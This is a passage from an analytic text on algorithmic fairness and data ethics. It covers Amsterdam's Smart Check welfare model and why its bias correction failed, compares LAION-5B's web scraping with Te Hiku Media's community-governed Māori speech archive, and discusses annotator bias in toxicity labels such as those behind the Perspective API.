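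The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary screening. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city then had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of bias for the first version of the model, and which group the model treated worse depended on the measure.

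| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of those with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false discovery rate is the complement of the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and the only one of the four measures on which Dutch applicants did worse. The city rejected it as too narrowly focused on efficiency. It chose the false positive share instead because needless investigations hurt people, and it wanted every group to bear an equal part of that burden.

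Using the false positive share was defensible, and the city tied this choice to a specific harm. But the measure divides wrongful flags by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did need investigating, which can make a gap between groups look smaller. The false positive share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 70% more often than Dutch ones.

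### The first test and the reweighting

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals.

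The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the cases. A mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 adds 1.25 times as much to that total as it would with the normal weight of 1.

An invented example shows how this can reduce bias. Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, half of them from each nationality group, and investigators found problems in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. A common formula sets each weight as

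weight = number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number of cases.

Half of all the cases had problems, so without any link to nationality there would be 250 cases of each kind.

| Type of case | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
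| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts problems. The model therefore stops relying on any input that was useful only because it was more common in one nationality group. Developers need people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

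The method worked on past data. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, also grew. Chouldechova had proved that this conflict between fairness measures arises for risk scores.

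Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that treating nationality groups equally overall does not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as women with a migration background. Correcting for that subgroup could still miss bias against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and bias becomes harder to detect as groups get smaller.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot began in April according to the city's records, but Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

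The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the applications the model flagged were about as likely to need investigating as those flagged by caseworkers.

In its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because they published the underlying counts and their code. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis, which weakens those counts as evidence.

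The two accounts may be closer on bias than they look. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may give a clearer answer, but a pilot of this size can reveal a worrying gap without proving that it would last.

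Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the correction failed. It may have overshot. The weights cancel the link between nationality and problems in a particular set of past cases, so the reweighted model gives lower scores than the first version did to the kinds of applicant who were often non-Western in those cases. If the link is weaker among new applicants, the adjustment is too strong, and Dutch applicants receive more than their share of wrongful flags. That would fit the reversal in the pilot, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

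The model had also learned only from people the city had investigated, not from the far larger number who had never aroused suspicion. A hypothetical model might flag half of faulty applications and a quarter of sound ones. In 1,000 past cases, half of them faulty, it would flag 250 people correctly and 125 wrongly. If only 100 of 1,000 new applications were faulty, it would flag 50 people correctly and 225 wrongly. The share of flags that are wrong would rise from a third to more than four-fifths, even though the model hadn't changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low for real applicants, and that raising it could easily have reduced the number of flags. It found the new bias harder to explain.

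In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The elected city council agreed with him in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

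### A failure of fairness methods or a success for testing

De Zwart regards the case as a failure of the whole approach, saying the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still gone ahead with something "fundamentally a bad idea". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also stresses that the system failed despite bias audits, outside experts and an explainable model.

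Amsterdam's pilot provides only narrow evidence against reweighting, because the city tried one method, corrected for one characteristic and used training cases that looked little like its real applicants. A model trained on a random sample of applications might have done better, but to build one the city would have had to investigate people it had no reason to suspect. The pilot does show that equal error rates on past data are poor evidence of equal error rates in use.

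The more favourable reading is that the city tested an idea and dropped it when it did not work. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the plan had been to "see if it was going to work". Such testing is less common than it should be. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

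The favourable reading is the better one for the question the city set itself, but the testing had gaps. The city had tried the first version without consequences for applicants. If it had done the same with the reweighted version on new applications, it would probably have found the reversal before any applicant faced an investigation because of it. The city also never checked whether the model was biased against people with children, and the journalists found that it was.

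After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city had no comparison of the two on the same applicants. It promised a report on bias among caseworkers but postponed it several times.

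### The Participation Council's objection

The people closest to welfare applicants had already said the city should not score applicants at all. A pilot could not settle that question because it could only test whether the model met its targets for bias and accuracy.

The Participation Council was an official advisory body on welfare. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city ordinance that governed it, the council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for benefit recipients, and the rest went to organisations that represented them. The council could advise the city's executive with or without being asked, and the executive had to explicitly consider its advice, but the council had no veto. When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to reply, with one extension of up to four more, and late advice did not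 count.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022, before the first test results came in, the council advised the city to stop. It had three objections:

- The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it was disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data in this way.
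- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city treated the advice mainly as a list of design faults. It removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. These changes did not address the objection about proportionality, which would apply even to a model with identical error rates for every group. The city could reply that its caseworkers already screened every application and that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations, but the pilot did not clearly show that the model was more accurate.

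The complaint about democratic control also had merit. Elected members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, when officials had originally planned to run the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the project, because there was "too much emotion in that group". But its members had practical concerns. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt her. She said the council had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested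 an algorithm that would instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. By the logic of the solutionism trap, the city should have compared such options before it built a fraud model.

This was consultation on the four-level scale of participation. The Participation Council changed the model's inputs but could not stop the project. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam gives participation a "crucial role" and notes that the elected council eventually shared many of the same concerns. But the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council asked the city to end it. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but does not mention that the council opposed the project.

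The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute was the reason. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members, which also has only an advisory role. Former council members cannot join it, which the city attributes to its two-term limit.

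### What affected people notice

The 15 committed advocates may not be typical of benefit recipients. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics surveyed a larger group of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, in line with the population. In the British sample, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with and without Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.

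Participants chose between a human official who would take longer to decide a claim, for instance eight weeks, and a faster AI system with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting it. Many people accepted some loss of accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant. The researchers also asked people in each group to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients estimated non-recipients' views more accurately. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

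The choices were hypothetical and concerned software that decides claims, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for investigation. Reluctance also does not prove that a system is harmful. But the results do undermine the common shortcut of surveying the general public or asking officials to imagine what recipients want. In the American sample, four-fifths of the answers came from people who did not receive benefits, so an average would have hidden their disagreement with recipients.

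Some researchers try to identify harms before anyone has built a system. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a language model to help write 40 short scenarios. Each was about AI in either medical diagnosis or hiring, and combined one of five kinds of bias with one of four roles, such as patient or developer. After a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm, 251 university students each read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms for each from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' categories. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. The researchers then arranged the most frequent answers in a grid by role and bias.

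The harms people expected from a given bias varied with the setting and the role, so a single checklist for all systems would miss some of them. However, the participants were mostly young computer science students, and the grid records the harms they imagined. Tantalaki and colleagues also left out harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. The list would have had no place for the Participation Council's complaint about democratic control. ECHO could help a development team think about harm early, but the team would still need to ask welfare recipients about it.

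People who handle complaints and disputes are another source of knowledge. Many Dutch authorities publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how much outsiders can learn from one city's register, using the entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The eight participants in the interviews, surveys and workshops came from city staff, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. Together they mapped who controls what in the system and how information about mistakes gets back to those in charge. The researchers then used a method from safety engineering to look for places where that control could fail.

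The maps showed hazards that the register alone did not, including wrongful denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the software's performance and residents' inability to contest a wrong decision. Eight participants are too few to estimate how common such problems are, and none took part as a benefit recipient. De Troya and colleagues deliberately chose intermediaries, reasoning that people can recognise an injustice without the legal or technical knowledge to prove it.

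Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register has a similar gap. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. The entry still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment of groups on almost all sensitive characteristics. It omits the pilot's results and the Participation Council's advice to stop.

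## Two ways of collecting data: LAION-5B and the Māori speech archive

The Participation Council objected to processing every welfare applicant's personal data. The same objection applies to the huge collections used to train image generators, because most people whose pictures are in them never applied for any benefit or service.

LAION-5B, published in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. Its makers did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of the Māori language from its own community and refuses to release them openly.

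### How LAION-5B was put together

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets and tools for machine learning. Companies such as OpenAI and Google had trained image models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures but had not released them. LAION's researchers wanted to let universities train similar models and outsiders inspect the data.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied since 2008. Their software searched the pages for images with alt-text, a description that a web page can include for people who cannot see the image. About 300 small cloud computers then downloaded the images. Each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so together they could handle 12 to 18 million an hour.

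The main filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and its caption into another list, v. The filter then calculated how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The LAION-5B team scored each image-caption pair by how well the caption fit the picture, with 1 as the highest possible score. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. The score does not measure whether a picture is private, degrading or illegal, so an abusive image with an accurate caption could score well.

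The team used other classifiers for those problems. It tried to remove illegal images but only tagged pornographic and offensive ones, so that users could decide what to leave out. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in products without careful checks. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. 404 Media reported that Stability AI, the company behind that model, had helped fund the dataset.

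### Hateful captions

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hateful text. They compared captions from LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, with captions from the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion. They ran samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. Their "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions with at least one of these probabilities above 0.5.

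The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. With samples this big, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The low end of the larger dataset's margin of error is about 12% above the high end of the smaller one's. At a rate of 0.344%, the English part of LAION-5B would contain about 8 million such captions.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but two datasets are not enough to establish that. As they acknowledge, LAION also lowered its similarity cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two datasets, so the looser filter may explain some of the rise. The result also depends on how one program, Pysentimiento, classifies hate. It assigned a 90% probability of hate to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan rather than hateful.

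Their finding about LAION's safety tags is more solid. The tags came from a classifier that checked only the images, although image generators learn from both images and captions. Among the image-caption pairs it rated as safe, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, and some inoffensive images were paired with text about sexual violence against women.

### Child abuse images and the cleaned release

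Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). The search relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise an image without anyone looking at it. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. Thiel also used classifiers and a search for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations checked.

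According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the Stanford team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 abuse images, a number it considered a significant undercount. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team flagged more than 3,000 suspected images in all. Some came from mainstream social media sites.

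LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it first heard about the findings from a journalist, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since an earlier private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). LAION compared the hashes of the original images with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children, though it could confirm the problem for only some of them. A broader filter removed at least 65 million more entries that had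 both a very high score for unsafe images and suspicious words. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that estimates of many thousands are therefore wrong. That bound covers only images its partners already knew about, because a hash list cannot identify an image that nobody has reported. LAION also says, plausibly, that many of the links were dead by the time it checked. But a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked when a developer downloaded the images two years earlier, so the count does not show how many abuse images a model was trained on.

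LAION now recommends that anyone collecting images from the web check them against such hash lists, because filters alone are not reliable enough. Checking LAION-5B this way before publication would probably have caught many of the known images. It would have required cooperation with child protection organisations but no advance in machine learning.

### Recordings from the community

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes. It tells its history in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). For decades its presenters interviewed elders in the language of the region, and staff recorded community meetings and ceremonies. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met to decide the organisation's direction. They confirmed that its purpose was to pass on a living language from one generation to the next,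 and directed it towards digital technology.

Te Hiku put its archive online in 2014, partly for the 84% of iwi members who live outside the region. It then digitised thousands of hours of old audio and began to transcribe interviews by hand. The work was so slow that in 2018 the organisation started a project called Kōrero Māori to teach computers the language.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the words spoken in them. According to *Power to the People* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, Māori volunteers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data to the trust it had earned as a broadcaster. It used speech recognition to build Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool, and also produced the first synthetic Māori voice.

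### Guardianship and the licence

Te Hiku considers itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, with duties to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants. It says it does not own the recordings. In its Kaitiakitanga Licence, Te Hiku promises to manage the data and any tools made from it under Māori custom, respect the people the data came from and return any benefit to them. Outsiders can ask for access, and Te Hiku decides whether to grant it by the same customs.

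The licence is deliberately not open. Te Hiku argues that most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology, so by publishing its data it would "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". A company with plenty of computing power could train a product on free recordings and sell it back to the people who made the recordings.

The terms differ between tools. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings, but Te Hiku Media forbids them to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Users of Rongo, a pronunciation app, let Te Hiku Media use their recordings to improve its own models and in Māori-led research on pronunciation. Sharing data with outside researchers can work. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) used speech data that Māori had shared "on trust", and its researchers consulted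 Te Hiku as they worked.

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so it cannot stop a company from collecting Māori speech posted elsewhere. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that people who upload recordings to Google's services give Google the right to make new works from them. This is one reason Te Hiku built its own platforms, including an app on which each iwi station controls its own material.

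This is the highest level on the four-level scale of participation, because a community organisation makes the decisions. It is less clear whom that organisation represents. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi in one region, but the 300 hours came from speakers across the country. Many of those speakers have no say in choosing Te Hiku's trustees, so its authority over their recordings rests on their trust and on the licence.

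Māori also disagree about what control should involve. Taiuru, who writes on Māori data, argues that discussions of data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership in favour of European ones, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. The Māori Language Commission has chosen to work with Google on the pronunciation of place names, and Waatea News' *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026) announced the improvement in July. The technologist Amber Craig takes a harder line in Hill's *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026), and wants data kept away from big companies that "don't care about us".

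Such disagreement makes it worth asking how Te Hiku chooses its trustees and how a speaker could withdraw a recording, but it is a poor reason to prefer scraping, because someone still decides on other people's behalf. LAION's engineers decided for everyone pictured in the dataset without belonging to or answering to any of the groups involved.

### Accuracy and cost

Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that Te Hiku's model transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. NVIDIA published the article and supplied the software toolkit, so it has an interest in the result. Accuracy also depends on the test, since clear reading aloud is much easier to transcribe than conversation.

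Standard tests may not help much here. Steven, Mahelona and Jones, all of Te Hiku, found grammatical errors, spelling mistakes and poor pronunciation in the popular benchmarks for languages like theirs, so they built a Māori benchmark. Their criticism supports the case for community collection, because fluent speakers can notice faults that a company scraping data in a hundred languages would miss. But Te Hiku is also one of the competitors, so its benchmark is not an independent test.

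Global companies had more money and computing power, but their tools still mispronounced Māori in 2024. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, called this unacceptable in RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024).

Public money paid for much of Te Hiku's work. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reported that the government awarded it NZ$13 million in 2019 for Papa Reo, a platform for speech and language tools. The grant runs for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ. It covers far more than recording, so it cannot be used to calculate a cost per hour of speech.

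Papa Reo is also meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools and keep control of their data (Indigenous Business Review, *Teaching the machines to speak*, November 2025). In December 2025, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* reported that Te Hiku's speech-to-text system was over 90% accurate, which suggests its accuracy had not changed much since 2024.

### Scale and other communities

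Three hundred hours is very little data for a large AI model. LAION's *News & releases* announces an open video dataset of 13 million hours, more than 40,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, because raw video is not transcribed speech, but no plausible number of volunteers could close a gap that large. *Which Humans* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) lists the conflict between scale and community-centred AI among the main difficulties for participatory work.

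How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to build. Te Hiku needed a tool for one language, and a few hundred hours of good recordings were enough to start. A company that wants a model to handle any subject in any language could not collect its data this way. It would have to accept a less capable model, pay for much more of its data, or scrape the web with better checks.

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, tried something in between with the ROOTS corpus. It assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 human and programming languages to train its language model BLOOM, released in 2022. Birhane and colleagues list the project among efforts at careful curation, but participants chose and documented the sources for only about 62% of the text. The rest came from a web crawl. Choosing a source is also a weaker step than asking the people who wrote the text for permission.

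Community collection has spread to other languages. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, relies on people who speak them. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) discusses it alongside Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, as an example of communities taking control of their data. Masakhane gathers data in the same way as Te Hiku, but it has generally published its datasets openly, while Te Hiku has refused to release its data.

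Much smaller groups can also collect data this way. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Community members started and designed the platform, and they govern it. Volunteers translate sentences and record speech, and elders lead the review. The data is intended for future translation and speech recognition tools, so it is too early to say whether a community of this size can collect enough for them.

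### Harm at the point of collection

Some critics of scraping argue that certain harms occur before training starts. They say that a collector who takes someone's image or voice without consent intrudes on their privacy, and then passes on copies that nobody can fully retrieve. Correcting a model's outputs later would not undo these harms. The argument depends on its premises about consent, privacy and the permanence of copies.

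The premise about consent is clearly true for LAION-5B, whose makers assumed that people had meant to share freely whatever was on the open web. That assumption is wrong for abuse images and for pictures that one person posted of another. It is more reasonable for a shop's photograph of its own chairs, and many entries show products or places. A holiday photo falls in between. If its use never has consequences for the person in it, that person may have been wronged but not harmed, in the terms of Diberardino and colleagues.

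Consent is also complicated for Te Hiku, because elders who spoke on the radio in the 1990s could not have agreed to their recordings being used for speech recognition, and many have since died. For them, guardianship takes the place of individual consent. Te Hiku also fears a different kind of loss, mainly that the community will lose control and income. A company that copied the recordings but never used them would violate Te Hiku's customs without yet taking any income from the community.

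On privacy, LAION replies that it distributes only links to already public content, not images. That reduces its responsibility but does not remove it, because anyone who trains a model on the dataset has to download the images, which creates new copies, and because a list can make scattered images easier to find. LAION recognised this second danger in 2024, when it gave people a way to remove illegal links from their old copies of the dataset. It mixed those links with tens of millions of harmless ones so that nobody could use the list of deletions to find abuse material.

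Each copy of a child abuse image violates the victim again, whatever a model later produces. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers thought the dataset was reinforcing the abuse of real victims who appear in it repeatedly. Stability AI defended itself in Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) by saying that it had filtered the LAION data before training and blocked unsafe prompts and outputs. These measures are worthwhile against new abuse images, which can hurt many more people, but they do nothing about the copies already made. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether removing images before training changes what a model can generate.

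The premise about permanence holds in practice for anything released openly. LAION could take down its own files and urge others to delete their copies, but it could not force them to. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* makes the same point about any open dataset whose images are not hosted centrally. Models are just as hard to recall. The Stanford report advised developers to withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

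The problem is much less certain to be permanent when a company keeps its data private, since the company could delete the images and train a new model. But outsiders would not know that it needed to do so. Birhane and Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it, while nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same searches on the private datasets behind their early image models. Te Hiku's archive is also closed to general inspection, but its speakers know that it exists and whom to ask about it.

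## Labelling toxic speech: whose judgement becomes the label

Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive. Developers usually combine the labels by majority vote or averaging, which can erase a minority's view before training starts.

Much of the evidence concerns the Perspective API, a free service that scores text for "toxicity". Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. They also found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 50 used its scores to measure abuse in online discussions, 61 to test language models and 29 to remove text before pre-training. Another 83 evaluated the tool itself. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

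### From a definition to a threshold

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this definition requires both conditions, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either one. An annotator could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if everyone in the thread enjoyed it and no one was likely to leave.

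*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google and Jigsaw staff collected ratings for one study. Candidates first had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of a 50-question test. Those who passed marked each comment as very toxic, toxic, unsure or not toxic. A test like this keeps out careless people, but it can also keep out people who disagree with the company about what is toxic. The researchers knew this, and left out of the test ambiguous comments about the groups they were studying.

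Someone then has to combine the ratings. Jigsaw showed each comment in a large set of news comments to between 3 and 10 people, and occasionally many more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 out of 10 called a comment toxic, a model trained on the ratings might predict a 70% chance that a reader would find it toxic, regardless of who the seven were.

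The finished model returns a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses it chooses the cut-off. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news organisations, gives a default of 0.8. Researchers have often used 0.7, and many did not report their choice.

Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and few real forums have such a high proportion. Where toxic comments are rarer, a larger share of the comments with the same score will be harmless, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the comment is toxic. Amsterdam's welfare model may have had the same problem, since it learned from cases in which faults were common.

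### Bias against African American English

African American English is a dialect common among, though not limited to, Black Americans. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult, but Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and traces the problem to annotators' labels.

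In one study, researchers took two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In both collections, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted false positives, meaning tweets that the classifier put in one of these categories but the annotators had not.

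| Training data | Label | False positives, African American English | False positives, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators had already marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the true rates would be higher.

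The classifiers showed a similar pattern in a separate collection of 56 million tweets, giving these labels to tweets in African American English more than twice as often as to tweets in White-aligned English. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

They also tested a remedy by having three separate groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the text, the second also saw the estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. In 42.5% of the first group's ratings of tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Workers said they were offended themselves in 26.9% of the first group's ratings of these tweets and 18.0% of the third group's.

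Adding a line of information is an easy fix, but the experiment does not show that it changed how workers understood the tweets. The new instructions also stated that certain words are considered harmless in African American English, so some workers may have just followed the instructions. Either way, the developer's instructions had a large effect on the labels.

Perspective's bias against words for identities had a different cause. In its early tests, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate those words with toxicity. This can happen even if every label is correct, so replacing the annotators would not help, but adding harmless comments that contain the same words would. Hartmann and colleagues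 credit Jigsaw with publishing this failure and running a public competition to fix it, which few companies do.

### Annotators' identities and beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that hiring more Black annotators might not be enough to correct the dialect bias. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post.

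For the anti-Black posts, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, were much less likely to rate the posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

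The researchers expected White raters to judge the posts in African American English more harshly than Black raters, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the participants in the first study were Black, so it could have missed a small difference. Conservative raters in the second study did find such posts somewhat more offensive.

Goyal and colleagues compared raters by identity on a larger scale. For each of 25,500 news comments, they collected five ratings from African American raters, five from LGBTQ raters and five from a control group who were neither. The groups called comments toxic at nearly the same rate overall. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's and not clearly different from the African American group's.

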